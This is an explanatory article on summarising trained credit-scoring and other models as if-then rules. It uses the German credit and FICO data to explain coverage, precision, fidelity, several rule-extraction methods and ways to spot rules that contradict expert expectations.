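# Using Rule Summaries to Find Unexpected Associations in a Trained Model

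## Rules, coverage and unexpected associations

A trained model makes its predictions from patterns that a learning program found in past cases, and these patterns are usually unwritten. One way to see them is to summarise the model in rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the model predicts this outcome". Most rules about credit are unsurprising. For example, longer loans go bad more often, and loans to borrowers with large savings go bad less often. Occasionally a rule contradicts what any lender would expect. An example from the German credit data, which covers 700 good loans and 300 bad ones, is "no checking account, therefore good credit risk". The "no checking account" label later turned out to be wrong, and these borrowers did have accounts.

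The loans come from a bank in southern Germany and date from 1973 to 1975. Fabris and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, counted 35 articles on algorithmic fairness that use the file, making it the third most popular data set in that field. Researchers still build on it, as in *Representation Fidelity* (2026). The file is a poor guide to lending today, but it is well suited to working through the definitions because it is small and public and its faults are well known.

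### Coverage, precision and base rate

The older version of the file, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), sorts borrowers into four categories by checking account status. The category labeled "no checking account" holds 394 loans, and 348 of those were good.

Coverage is the share of cases that meet a rule's conditions, here 394 out of 1,000, or 39.4%. Precision is the share of covered cases that have the outcome the rule names. Measured on the recorded outcomes, it is 348 out of 394, or 88.3%. Precision means little without the base rate, the share of all cases with the outcome, which is 70% here. A rule with no conditions ("every applicant is a good risk") has 100% coverage and 70% precision, so conditions that give a precision of only 70% in this file do not help predict the outcome.

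The counts hold up against other copies of the data. Penn State's *Analysis of German Credit Data*, a page from a statistics course, has a table in which the category holds 49.71% of one class of loans and 15.33% of the other. The column headings "good" and "bad" are the wrong way round, but the arithmetic gives this away: 49.71% of 700 is 348 loans and 15.33% of 300 is 46, whereas 49.71% of 300 would be 149.1 loans. Raco, in *Mitigating Credit Risk in Banking*, tabulated the corrected file and also got 394. All four categories, with the labels of the uncorrected file, come out like this:

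| Label in the uncorrected file | Loans | Good loans | Precision of "therefore good" (recorded outcomes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 marks | 274 | 139 | 50.7% |
| 0 to under 200 marks | 269 | 164 | 61.0% |
| 200 marks or more, or salary paid in for at least a year | 63 | 49 | 77.8% |
| No checking account | 394 | 348 | 88.3% |

Repayment improves as the account balance rises, but it is best among people with no account. This result is unexpected, and it would matter most to a lender. The file includes a table of costs in which accepting a bad customer costs five times as much as refusing a good one, so lending pays only where more than five in six borrowers (83.3%) are good. If the bank had to decide on account status alone, it would lend only to people "without an account".

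The base rate is also suspect, because the sample heavily overrepresents bad loans. *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* (Szepannek and Lübke, 2021) gives their share as around 5% in the original sources, against 30% in the file. If the extra bad loans were a random draw from all the bank's bad loans, weighting them back down to 5% gives the rule a coverage of about 48% and a precision of 98.4%, against a base rate of 95%. The rule's advantage over the base rate shrinks from 18 percentage points to 3.4. The difference in the rate of bad loans is still large, since only 1.6% of the covered loans go bad, compared with 5% overall.

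### The model, the record and the world

The rule "no checking account, therefore good credit risk" can be a claim about the model's predictions, the recorded outcomes, or the world. People easily confuse these claims, partly because the term "precision" is used for both predictions and recorded outcomes.

A decision tree on the Penn State page shows how much a rule's precision on the model's predictions can differ from its precision on the recorded outcomes. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. This one was trained on half of the loans and merges the 394-loan category with its 63-loan neighbour. The merged group contains 239 of the training loans, of which 206 were good, so the rule "in this group, therefore good" has a precision of 86.2% on the recorded outcomes. The tree predicts "good" for 228 of the 239, so the rule's precision on the model's predictions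 is 95.4%. After the course authors pruned the tree by cutting back its smaller branches, it predicted "good" for all 239. This raised the precision on the model's predictions to 100%, while the precision on the recorded outcomes stayed at 86.2%.

A rule that fits a model's predictions perfectly may still not show how the model arrives at them. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) gives an example from credit data released by the scoring company FICO. For all 700 people with an external risk score below 63 and a revolving debt burden above 73, the model predicts a high risk of default. The paper states that such rules summarise patterns and do not explain the model's computations. The model might rely on other inputs that tend to go with these two conditions instead of using either one directly.

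"All 700 people" also means all such people in the data set. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), a rule is consistent with the model if no case in the data that meets the rule's conditions gets the opposite prediction. Checking a rule this way on 1,000 loans shows only how the model treats those loans. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) applies a stricter standard, under which the rule must hold for every possible input. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of features, so in general they can't all be checked one by one. The paper found that rules from two existing methods often failed this standard.

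Claims about the world go further still. A modest claim is that the next thousand applicants will behave like the last, and a more ambitious one is causal. Szepannek and Lübke distinguish the two with the usual notation, in which Pr(*y*|*x*) is the probability of an outcome among people observed to have some feature, and Pr(*y*|*do*(*x*)) is its probability if somebody intervenes to give them that feature. A precision of 88.3% estimates only Pr(*y*|*x*). Even with a correct label, it would give a bank no reason to think that customers would become more reliable if they closed their accounts.

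### Kinds of explanation

A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over all cases, and a local explanation concerns a single prediction. Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval*, worked with a model of 301 rules that predicts the risk of arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. Their global explanation ranks risk factors across all the rules, with body mass index at the top, as clinicians would expect. Their local explanations use only the rules that apply to one patient. They suggest that an unexpected factor in the global ranking may point to a previously unknown correlation or to a fault in the model.

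A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate the predictions of a complex one, either on all cases or only on cases similar to a given one. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) presents LORE, a method that explains one prediction at a time. According to *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), LORE generates artificial cases similar to the one being explained, collects the complex model's prediction for each, and fits a small decision tree to the results. For one applicant in the German credit data, it produced a rule with four conditions, including a loan of more than 836 marks and home ownership. LORE's precision is a share of the artificial cases, so it is not comparable with the 88.3% above.

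A summary's fidelity is the share of cases on which it gives the same prediction as the model. For a single rule, Umbrico and colleagues count only the cases the rule covers, so fidelity is the same as precision on the model's predictions (95.4% for the unpruned tree above). Fidelity does not measure whether the model is right, and a perfect copy of a model that has learned something false will contain the same falsehood. If fidelity is low, a surprising rule may come from the summary rather than the model.

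Feature attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP don't use rules. They score how much each input raised or lowered a prediction, for example how much account status raised one applicant's score. These scores include no conditions, so they can't be used to calculate coverage.

### Why begin with the rules that cover most cases

A rule that covers 39.4% of applicants affects many people if it is wrong, but it also rests on enough cases to estimate its precision reliably. *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) contains a rule with a precision of 87%, close to the 88.3% here, but it covers just 15 cases, two of which belong to the other class. A conventional 95% interval for precision runs from about 62% to 96% for that rule, and from 85% to 91% for the rule here, which is correct in 348 of 394 cases. Narrow rules are also far more common, so a search through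 thousands of them will find some striking ones by chance.

An expert has time to check a dozen rules for ones that look wrong, but probably not 301. If each rule covers at least a tenth of the cases and no two rules overlap, there can be at most ten. Broader rules are not necessarily less precise. The 2021 survey shows one rule with a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.01, and another with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.37.

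An analyst who keeps only broad rules loses sight of what happens to small groups, and of much of what happens when conditions combine. The Penn State tree contains an example of both. Of the 239 loans in its favourable group, 72 were for miscellaneous purposes, and a quarter of those went bad. Eleven of the 72 borrowers also had credit elsewhere, and seven of those 11 loans went bad, compared with 11 of the other 61. The broad rule is wrong about most of the 11. Pruning removed this branch, perhaps rightly, since 11 loans are little evidence. But in a file of this size, there will be similarly little evidence about any group that makes up 2% of the cases, and a list of broad rules will not show whether a model treats such a group badly.

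### Surprising and false are different things

An unexpected association is a link between an input and an outcome that contradicts a previously stated expectation, whether or not the link is real. The label therefore depends on the expectation as much as on the data. Several other terms describe where a link comes from.

A spurious association helps prediction in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. For example, if a clerk had entered all the good loans first, the row number would predict repayment. A data artefact is a pattern produced by how people recorded, coded or labelled the data, such as the missing checking account. The categories overlap, because the row number is also an artefact.

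A confounder is a third factor that links the input and the outcome by affecting both. If the label had been correct, the borrowers without an account might have been well-off people who banked elsewhere, and their wealth would explain both the missing account and the repayment. Szepannek and Lübke draw this as a fork, *X* ← *C* → *Y*, with *C* as the common cause. A selection effect comes from which cases entered the data. Fabris and colleagues note that the file contains only people who were granted a loan by the bank. An applicant who got a loan without having an account presumably had something else in their favour, and the applicants the bank refused have no repayment record to compare.

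Surprise is not a reliable sign of error, however. In Penn State's table of the German data, 67 of the 154 borrowers who owned a house or land had bad loans (43.5%), compared with 60 of the 282 with no known assets (21.3%). Szepannek and Lübke found the same pattern in the corrected file, saw no plausible business reason for it, and removed the variable from their model. That is common practice in credit scoring and may have been sensible. But the association accurately describes the recorded outcomes, and it may also hold outside the file. Owners may have taken larger loans, or the bank may have been less strict with them, but the counts alone are not enough to tell.

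The opposite case, where a wrong rule looks unsurprising, is more worrying because nobody looks for it. In the uncorrected file, the code table swaps the labels for foreign and non-foreign workers, so 963 of the 1,000 borrowers appear as foreign workers and the 37 who actually were foreign appear as not foreign. Of those 37, 33 (89.2%) had good loans, against 69.3% of the rest. An analyst who expected locals to be the safer borrowers would see that expectation confirmed and move on. With so few foreign workers in the sample, the size of the gap is uncertain, but the analyst would get its direction wrong. A search for surprising rules would miss this one, so a few of the unsurprising rules need checking too.

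When a rule contradicts expectation, the analyst first recounts its coverage and precision, keeping the model's predictions separate from the recorded outcomes. The analyst then checks whether the model relies on the condition or whether the condition merely accompanies something else the model uses. The next step is to check the codes, the labels and how the data were recorded. Confounders and selection effects come last because they take the most work and the most outside knowledge, and an error found earlier can make that work unnecessary. For example, there is no need to explain why people without bank accounts repay their loans so well if a coding error listed people with accounts as having none.

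## How to extract rules that cover many cases

The bank-account rule in the German data has only one condition, so an analyst could find it by sorting a table. Longer rules are harder to find by hand, because 20 inputs with four categories each allow 3,040 pairs of conditions and 72,960 triples. Programs look for such rules in one of four ways. They extract rules from a model made of decision trees, train a simpler model on the predictions, search for rules with no exceptions in the data, or merge the explanations of many single predictions.

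### Reading paths out of a tree ensemble

This approach requires a model made of decision trees and access to the inside of that model. A random forest, for example, combines the predictions of several hundred trees, each trained on a random sample of the cases. Each path from the top of a tree to an end point is a rule, because a case reaches that end point only if it meets every condition on the path. *SR4-Fit* (2026), which presents a recent method of this type, gives the example rule "*X*₁ ≤ 2.7 and *X*₃ > 1.4".

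Extracting rules from a random forest is difficult because the forest contains so many paths. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of summarising forests of 500 trees. In one simulation, the tree most like the rest of its forest had 671 splits and so 672 paths, each of which is a rule. Five hundred trees of that size would contain 336,000 rules.

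Most of the work therefore goes into reducing the number and length of the rules. A path through a tree often tests the same input twice, so "age over 30, income under 2,000, age over 45" shortens to "age over 45, income under 2,000". Paths that recur in several trees can count as one, but two trees rarely split a numeric input at exactly the same value. SIRUS, a method from 2021, avoids this problem by allowing splits only at a few fixed points in each input's distribution, and it keeps the paths that appear in the most trees.

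inTrees, from 2019, removes redundant conditions and then builds an ordered list. It takes the rule with the fewest errors, sets aside the cases that rule covers, recalculates the other rules on the cases left over, and repeats. Coverage only breaks ties, so a precise rule about a few cases beats a slightly less precise rule about many. An analyst who wants broad rules has to set a minimum coverage as well.

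The most common problem with inTrees is that its rule list can disagree with the forest it is supposed to describe, because inTrees takes its conditions from the forest but counts errors against the recorded outcomes. Mairhöfer and colleagues found that inTrees had the best average rank of all the methods for agreement with the forest on 39 real classification data sets, but its agreement was generally poor in the simulations where the outcome was a number instead of a class.

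In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) replace the step-by-step selection with one optimisation that controls both the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. They report better results than existing extraction algorithms. The older software is also becoming awkward to use because CRAN, the main package archive for the statistical language R, removed both inTrees and SIRUS in January 2026 after their maintainers failed to fix faults.

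### Training a surrogate on the model's predictions

Training a surrogate requires only inputs and the model's prediction for each row, so it works for any kind of model. The analyst replaces the data's outcome column with the predictions, trains a small tree, rule list or rule set, and measures fidelity on rows the surrogate has not seen. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, note that training on the predictions instead of the true outcomes can raise fidelity substantially.

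The simplest way to get broad rules is to set a minimum size for the end points of a surrogate tree. Mairhöfer and colleagues required each one to hold at least 10% of the training cases. The choice of tree algorithm also affects which inputs appear in the rules. CART tries every possible cut on every input, so a loan amount with hundreds of distinct values is more likely to be chosen for a split than a yes-or-no question. CTree first tests which input is most clearly associated with the predictions, then looks for a cut on that input. Both did slightly worse than inTrees on the classification data, and CTree is the safer choice if the suspicious inputs are categories.

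A surrogate can have high fidelity and still use different inputs from the model. In one simulation with 20 inputs, the outcome depended on whether exactly one of two particular inputs was switched on. RuleFit, which builds a weighted set of rules, reproduced the forest's predictions better than any other method, but the inputs it used matched the forest's poorly. A surprising rule from a surrogate therefore needs checking, and a later section covers tests of whether the model relies on it. Fidelity, like precision, also needs a baseline. If a model approves 80% of applicants, the summary "approve everyone" already has 80% fidelity.

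Surrogates work especially poorly on data in which most entries are empty. Ramon and colleagues describe a study that predicted personal traits from Facebook likes, in which one of the best predictors of high intelligence was liking the page "Curly Fries". Users liked an average of 170 out of 55,814 pages, so the average page covers 0.3% of users, and a rule about a single page typically describes few people. Ramon and colleagues therefore group the inputs into broader ones, such as categories of pages, before extracting the rules. Across nine data sets, they found that rules built on such groups imitated the model better. These rules are less detailed, however, and one about food pages in general would not show the association between "Curly Fries" and high intelligence.

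### How order and overlap change a rule

The end points of a tree never overlap, so each of its rules can be read alone. This is not true of a rule list, in which each rule applies only to the cases that the earlier rules have left over. Take 100 invented applicants, of whom a model predicts "good" for 60:

| Applicants | Number | Predicted good |
|---|---|---|
| No checking account, large savings | 25 | 25 |
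| No checking account, small savings | 15 | 5 |
| Checking account, large savings | 10 | 10 |
| Checking account, small savings | 50 | 20 |

On its own, the rule "no checking account, therefore good" covers 40 applicants and has a precision of 75% on the model's predictions, against a base rate of 60%. If a rule list begins with "large savings, therefore good", that rule removes 35 applicants, including 25 of the 40 without a checking account. The model predicts "bad" for ten of the remaining 15, so the next rule in the list is "otherwise, if no checking account, then bad", with a precision of 67%.

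Both statements about checking accounts are correct. But an analyst who overlooked the word "otherwise" would conclude that the model penalises people without an account, even though the model predicts "good" for three quarters of them. Fidelity hardly helps to choose between the orders. The list that starts with savings and ends with "otherwise bad" agrees with the model on 75 of the 100 applicants, and the list that starts with "no checking account, therefore good" agrees on 70.

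Rule sets have a similar problem, because several rules can apply to the same person. RuleFit adds up a weight for each rule that applies. A plain least-squares fit to the table gives large savings a weight of +0.64 and no checking account a weight of −0.04, because the savings rule already explains most of the good predictions. RuleFit also penalises weights to keep the set short, so it might drop the checking-account rule and leave the unexpected association out of the summary. SIRUS complicates this further, because each of its rules also gives a prediction for the cases that fail its conditions.

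An analyst can count all the cases each rule covers, ignoring the rule's position and weight, and report this count beside the one from the list. If the two counts differ greatly, the analyst can tell which other rule to examine.

### Searching for globally consistent rules

*Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Rudin and Shaposhnik, 2019) explains decisions with globally consistent rules, which have no exceptions in the data. If a bank tells a customer that it refused them a loan because of their short credit history, they may know someone with an equally short history who got one. With a globally consistent rule, no past customer can be a counterexample.

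The search needs a table of cases with the model's predictions, and it starts from one case. The program turns every input into yes-or-no conditions, such as "risk score at most 63", and keeps those that the chosen case meets. From these it selects a set *R*. To find the shortest rule, it solves this problem:

> minimise |*R*|, such that every case with the opposite prediction fails at least one condition in *R*

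Here |*R*| is the number of conditions. To find the rule with the most coverage, the program solves a different one:

> maximise *n*(*R*), such that every case with the opposite prediction fails at least one condition in *R*, and |*R*| ≤ *L*

In this version *n*(*R*) is the number of cases that meet every condition in *R*, and *L* is the longest rule the analyst will accept. It is also possible to combine the aims by maximising *w*ₛ*n*(*R*) − *w*꜀|*R*|. With *w*ₛ = 1 and *w*꜀ = 10, a longer rule wins only if each extra condition brings in more than ten extra cases. (The example in the paper has these two values the wrong way round.)

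Finding the shortest rule is a version of the minimum set cover problem. Each condition excludes some of the cases with the opposite prediction, and the program must find the fewest conditions that together exclude all of them. The problem is NP-hard, so the time to solve it exactly can grow very quickly with the size of the data. But solving it took under seven seconds per rule on FICO's credit data, which has about 10,000 cases.

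The shortest rule is often a narrow one. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* gives figures for every case in the FICO data:

| Search | Average number of conditions | Cases whose rule covers fewer than ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest rule | 2.9 | 9.7% |
| Most coverage at the shortest length | 2.9 | 4.7% |
| Most coverage, one more condition allowed | 3.6 | 1.2% |
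| Most coverage, two more conditions allowed | 4.4 | 0.2% |

Longer rules can cover more people because each condition can be looser when more are available, although adding a condition without loosening the others can only shrink a rule's coverage. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* describes a program that finds the shortest possible rule length and maximises coverage at that length. The program then allows more conditions, one at a time, and returns the shortest rule whose coverage exceeds a threshold the user sets.

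### The 700-person rule

The rule about 700 people came from running this search for applicant 6 in the FICO data. The external risk score combines several markers of risk, and a higher score means lower risk. The revolving burden is a person's balance on credit cards and similar accounts as a percentage of the limit. Applicant 6 meets both of the rule's conditions, a score of at most 63 and a burden of at least 73%. Everyone the model predicts to be low risk has a higher score or a lower burden, so the rule excludes them all. The 700 people who meet both conditions make up 7.1% of the data.

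The rule's precision on the model's predictions is 100% by construction, but its precision on the recorded outcomes can be lower. The model's accompanying display also used such rules to retrieve similar past cases. In one published example, the model had predicted "bad" for all five retrieved borrowers, but one of them had repaid.

*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* cautions that its rules "do not explain the global model's computations", and Rudin and Shaposhnik illustrate the point with an example from criminal justice. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in data on reoffending, so a rule that names race can match the predictions of a model that does not take race as an input. The FICO model is an open scoring system, so we can check whether it uses the conditions in a rule. It assigns 1.799 risk points, the most it gives for the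 external score, to scores of 63 or lower, so it does use the first condition directly. If the model were closed, we could not tell this from the rule alone.

The 2021 paper lists three more rules, two of which involve missing values in ways that may be unexpected. One covers 294 people with a risk score of at least 81 and no value for the time since their last credit inquiry, for whom the model predicts low risk. Another covers 400 people for whom the model predicts high risk, and one of its conditions is that the figure for their instalment debt is not missing. In both rules, a missing value is associated with the safer prediction, much as "no checking account" is in the German data. There may be a good reason, such as people with no instalment loans having no figure to report, but the rules can't confirm this.

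Requiring a rule to be consistent also reduces its coverage. The unpruned Penn State tree's rule for its favourable account group covers 239 loans and has 11 exceptions, all among the 72 loans for miscellaneous purposes. Adding the condition "and not for miscellaneous purposes" makes the rule consistent but reduces its coverage to 167 loans, because the condition removes 61 correctly described loans along with the 11 exceptions. For a first look at a model, I would not insist on consistency; a precision of 95% on the model's predictions is usually enough.

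### Rules that fail outside the data

A rule can pass the test on the data but fail on other inputs, for example because only a few past customers met its conditions. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* measured how often this happens with two existing tools, MinSetCover and Anchor. MinSetCover searches for the shortest consistent rule, as described above. Anchor, from 2018, is designed to find a rule that holds with high probability. It adds conditions to a rule for one case and tests each version on randomly generated inputs that meet the conditions.

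The experiment used decision trees for Taiwanese credit card data and US census data, and neural networks for the FICO data and Yelp reviews. Each tool produced one rule per case, for 10,000 cases in each data set (100 for Yelp). A separate program, GeCo, then held the rule's conditions fixed, varied everything else, and looked for an input with the opposite prediction. If it found one, the rule was inconsistent. A condition counted as redundant if the rule stayed consistent without it.

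On the census data, 97.4% of MinSetCover's rules and about 87.0% of Anchor's were inconsistent. Anchor's rules also tended to be too long, usually with three or four redundant conditions. The next test used artificial models that were themselves single rules, so the right answer was known. When the true rule had two conditions, 61.7% of Anchor's rules and 44.6% of MinSetCover's were consistent. When it had six, the figures fell to 7.8% for Anchor and 1.3% for MinSetCover.

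MinSetCover checks rules only against the rows in the data, so its poor census figures mostly reflect how few of the possible inputs a data set contains. Some of the counterexamples may also describe people who could not exist, since the paper leaves open how to represent dependencies between inputs. However, GeCo sometimes misses counterexamples, so a rule that passes its check may still be inconsistent.

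A redundant condition can reduce a rule's coverage for no gain. It can also put an irrelevant input into the rule, which an expert may mistake for an unexpected association. Removing conditions one at a time and recounting the cases after each removal is an easy precaution.

Counterexamples can also help repair a rule. In the paper's illustration, a bank refuses a customer aged 50 with four open accounts, an income of 500 and debts of 10,000. The draft rule is "refuse anyone aged 50 or under with at least four accounts". GeCo finds two variations of this customer that the model would approve, one with an income of 900 and a fifth account, the other with an income of 600 and debts of 2,000. The condition "income at most 500" excludes both, so the program adds it to the rule and searches again. It stops when GeCo finds no more counterexamples.

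### Merging local rules into a global set

The fourth route starts from explanations of single predictions. It requires a model that will answer queries about artificial cases, because tools such as LORE and Anchor generate these to explain each prediction. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, argue that a model which is complicated overall is often simple in the neighbourhood of one case, and that similar cases tend to have similar explanations. Their procedure runs as follows:

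1. Produce a local rule for every case in the training data.
2. Measure the distance between each pair of rules as one minus the number of cases that both cover, divided by the number that at least one covers. If two rules cover 100 and 80 cases and share 60, the distance is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5.
3. Replace the two closest rules with a more general rule that covers everything either of them covered.
4. Repeat until one rule is left, keeping a record of the merges as a tree diagram.
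5. Cut the diagram at the point with the best balance between fidelity and the number of rules.

In a preliminary test, merging reduced about 600 rules to about 50, with comparable fidelity. The test used a random forest trained on COMPAS, a data set of more than 10,000 criminal defendants with scores for their risk of reoffending.

The third step, merging the rules, is the risky one. For one applicant in the German data, Anchor's rule requires a "critical" credit history and a loan of at most 18 months. LORE's rule for the same applicant also requires the critical history, but its other conditions concern the loan amount, housing and other debtors. A simple merge would keep only the shared condition, the critical history. The merged rule would then apply to people with large, long loans whom neither original rule covered. A merged rule's coverage and precision therefore need to be measured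 again on real cases, even if the original rules were precise.

### Rules from tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a large neural network that, after training on many tables, can predict a column of a new table without further training. It has no short list of paths that can be read as rules, and early work used it only to support other rule-learning methods. *Discovering Association Rules in High-Dimensional Small Tabular Data* (2025) used the internal representations of one such model, TabPFN, to improve a separate rule-learning network.

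Karabulut, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules*, extract rules from the foundation model itself. Their method, TabProbe, gives the model the table as context and has it predict values for a made-up row in which one or two columns have definite values and the rest are undecided. If the definite values are plausible according to the model, and some other value has a predicted probability of at least 0.8, TabProbe records a rule. In their example, a hepatitis patient with "antiviral = yes" and "malaise = yes" has a predicted probability of survival of 0.92, so TabProbe records the rule "if antiviral = yes and malaise = yes, then the patient survives".

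One comparison covered three foundation models and FP-Growth, a standard program that counts combinations directly in the data. On five medical tables of about 100 rows, the foundation models produced an average of 286 to 378 rules, and FP-Growth produced 430 to 1,462, depending on its settings. Total coverage was similar, at 98% or more, but the foundation models' rules were less precise on the recorded data (83% to 86%, against 90% to 92%). On five larger tables, the foundation models still produced 5,177 to 12,238 rules.

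A list of 5,000 rules is too long to read, but these counts include rules that predict any column from any other. An analyst who cares about one outcome can extract only the rules that predict that column. So far the method handles only categorical data, and it is slow on large tables because the model predicts one column at a time. No real applicant resembles a row with most of its columns undecided, and the model's prediction for such a row can differ from its predictions for actual people who meet the same conditions. These rules therefore also need a recount on complete cases.

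### Choosing the settings

Minimum coverage has the largest effect on what an analyst sees. A floor of 10% keeps the list short, but in the German data it would exclude any rule about the account category with 63 loans or the 37 foreign workers. A second search with a floor of 2% or 3% can find rules about such groups, but the analyst should treat them as more likely to be due to chance. Software often has a setting for minimum "support" instead, a term with two meanings. Rudin and Shaposhnik use it for the number of cases that meet the conditions. Karabulut and colleagues use it for the share of all cases that meet the conditions *and* have the outcome. For the bank-account rule, that share is 34.8%, while coverage is 39.4%.

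The required precision should be well above the base rate. Two or three conditions per rule is a sensible starting length. The consistent rules for the FICO data averaged 2.9 conditions, and SIRUS by default returns ten rules from trees at most two levels deep.

Numeric inputs need to be split into ranges, and the choice of cut points determines which rules are possible. The FICO model splits the external risk score at 63, 70, 75 and 80. Coarse ranges like these give broader rules and don't necessarily make a model worse. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, every type of model tested on both versions of the data was more accurate with ranges than with the original numbers. Some tools place the cut at the value of the case they are explaining, which makes rules too narrow. If a model refuses everyone with a value below 10 and the applicant has a 3, the rule will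 cover only values of 3 or less. Moving each cut outwards until precision drops will recover the missing coverage.

The last choice is which data to use. Training data are the natural place to look for what a model has learned, but a rule picked from thousands of candidates will look better on those data than it is. Finding rules in one half of the cases and measuring them again in the other half gives a fairer figure. Artificial cases are useful for finding exceptions, but coverage measured on them doesn't show how many real people a rule affects. Repeating the extraction on several random samples also helps, because a rule that appears in only one may depend on a few unusual cases. An expert's time is better spent on rules that appear in several samples.

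## How to find the rules that contradict expert expectations

Even a stable list of broad rules can be long, and most of them will be obvious to anyone who knows the field. Sorting by precision makes this worse because it can rank obvious rules above surprising ones. Padmanabhan and Tuzhilin (1997), in *Unexpectedness as a Measure of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery*, compare two patterns that a supermarket might find. The first is that Saturday is the busiest day, which is true in 98% of weeks but which every manager already knows. The second is that shoppers ignore the coupons offered on Fridays, which contradicts what managers assume but is true in only 60% of weeks.

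To find rules that contradict expert expectations, an analyst needs a record of those expectations, which the experts should write before they read any rules. Afterwards it is too easy to explain a result away. Padmanabhan and Tuzhilin started from the belief that professionals shop more at weekends, but found that in December these shoppers buy more on weekdays. After seeing the rule, they thought it made sense, perhaps because of the holidays. They may be right, but without the earlier belief the rule could have seemed like common knowledge. Similarly, a lender who reads "no checking account, therefore good credit risk" may accept a plausible explanation and never ask whether the label is correct.

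### What to write down

*Using General Impressions to Analyze Discovered Classification Rules* (Liu, Hsu and Chen, 1997) introduces a notation for experts who have only a rough idea of how things work. "Saving > → approved" means that more savings make approval more likely. "Age << → approved" means that being neither too young nor too old helps. Braces pick out categories, as in "jobless {no} → approved", and a vertical bar means that an input matters in some way the expert can't specify. Experts can also express combinations, such as large savings making up for having no job.

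The notation has no symbol for an input that should *not* matter. In a worked example, Liu and colleagues compared seven rules from a credit-screening data set of 125 people with eight impressions. One of the rules was "female and aged 25 or under, therefore no credit". None of the impressions mentioned sex, so the program compared only the rest of the rule with the impression that youth counts against an applicant, and gave the rule a perfect score for conformity. The program also listed the rule separately, among those with an input the user had not anticipated. But if the user had been able to write "sex should not matter", the rule would have appeared as a contradiction.

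For the German data, a lender's list might begin like this:

| Input | Expectation | Share of good loans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking account | Repayment improves with the balance, and people without an account do no better than people with a low balance | 50.7%, 61.0% and 77.8% as the balance rises; 88.3% with no account | Last category contradicts it |
| Property | Owners of a house or land repay better than people with no known assets | 56.5% of owners; 78.7% of people with no known assets | Contradicts it |
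| Foreign worker | Should not matter | 89.2% of people labelled "not foreign"; 69.3% of the rest | Contradicts it, but only 37 loans carry the first label |

The property figures use the corrected labels, and the other two rows use the uncorrected ones. The labels for these two property groups are swapped in the original UCI file, so the expectation about owners appears to hold there.

The last row contains the swapped labels from the first section, which seem to confirm that locals are the safer borrowers. An analyst who wrote "should not matter" would have to look into them.

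It also helps to record how sure the expert is. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin (1995), in *On Subjective Measures of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery*, distinguish hard beliefs, which no evidence can change, from soft ones, which the user is willing to revise. If a pattern contradicts a hard belief, the data are wrong, as when more students answer a course survey than registered for the course. In credit, a hard belief might be that nobody has worked for more years than they have lived. Nearly all expectations about who repays loans are soft. If a pattern contradicts a soft belief, the expert should check the data and change the belief only if the data turn out to be right.

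Silberschatz and Tuzhilin also propose a formula for how interesting a pattern is:

> *I*(*p*, *B*) = Σ |P(*α*|*p*, *ξ*) − P(*α*|*ξ*)| / P(*α*|*ξ*)

Here *p* is the new pattern, *ξ* is the earlier evidence, and the sum runs over every soft belief *α* in the set *B*. Each term is the relative change in the expert's confidence in one belief. In their example, someone is 85% confident that students rate instructors more highly than courses. A report that fits this belief raises the confidence to 89%, and one that contradicts it lowers it to 79%. The relative changes are about 5% and 7%, so the contradicting report counts as more interesting.

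To use the formula, someone has to estimate how probable each pattern would be if the belief were true and if it were false. Liu and colleagues object that these probabilities are hard to obtain in practice. For most purposes, the ratings "certain", "fairly sure" and "a guess" are enough.

Bui-Thi, Meysman and Laukens point out that writing beliefs by hand is laborious, and propose detecting them automatically from the data. This is risky if the aim is to find errors in those same data. A program that learned its beliefs from the German file could include "no checking account, therefore good" among them and report the exceptions as surprises.

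### A formal definition

The most practical definition comes from Padmanabhan and Tuzhilin (1998), in *A Belief-Driven Method for Discovering Unexpected Patterns*. Take a belief "if *X*, then *Y*" and a rule "if *A*, then *B*". The rule is unexpected if it meets three conditions:

1. *B* and *Y* contradict each other.
2. Enough cases in the data meet both *A* and *X*.
3. Among those cases, *B* holds with at least the required precision. (The 1997 paper requires more than 50%.)

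The bank-account rule is the simplest case because the rule and the belief have the same condition but opposite outcomes. The belief is "no checking account, therefore bad", and the rule is "no checking account, therefore good". The condition applies to 394 loans, and the rule's precision on the recorded outcomes is 88.3%.

Penn State's unpruned decision tree gives a less direct example. The belief is that borrowers in its favourable account group are good risks, and the rule is "miscellaneous purpose and credit elsewhere, therefore bad". Eleven training loans meet the conditions of both, and seven of them went bad, so the rule's precision on these loans is 63.6%. Whether 11 loans are enough depends on the minimum the analyst sets. Some of Padmanabhan and Tuzhilin's published rules are based on 1% of their shopping data, or about 870 purchases. One percent of the tree's 500 training loans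 is five, so a minimum number of cases is safer than a minimum share.

The definition assumes that a belief should hold in every large subgroup as well as overall. In Padmanabhan and Tuzhilin's example, birds fly unless they are penguins. An expert who knows of an exception has to include it in the belief ("birds other than penguins fly"), or the program will return the exception as a surprise. A lender who thinks long loans are risky, except for mortgages, should state that exception in advance.

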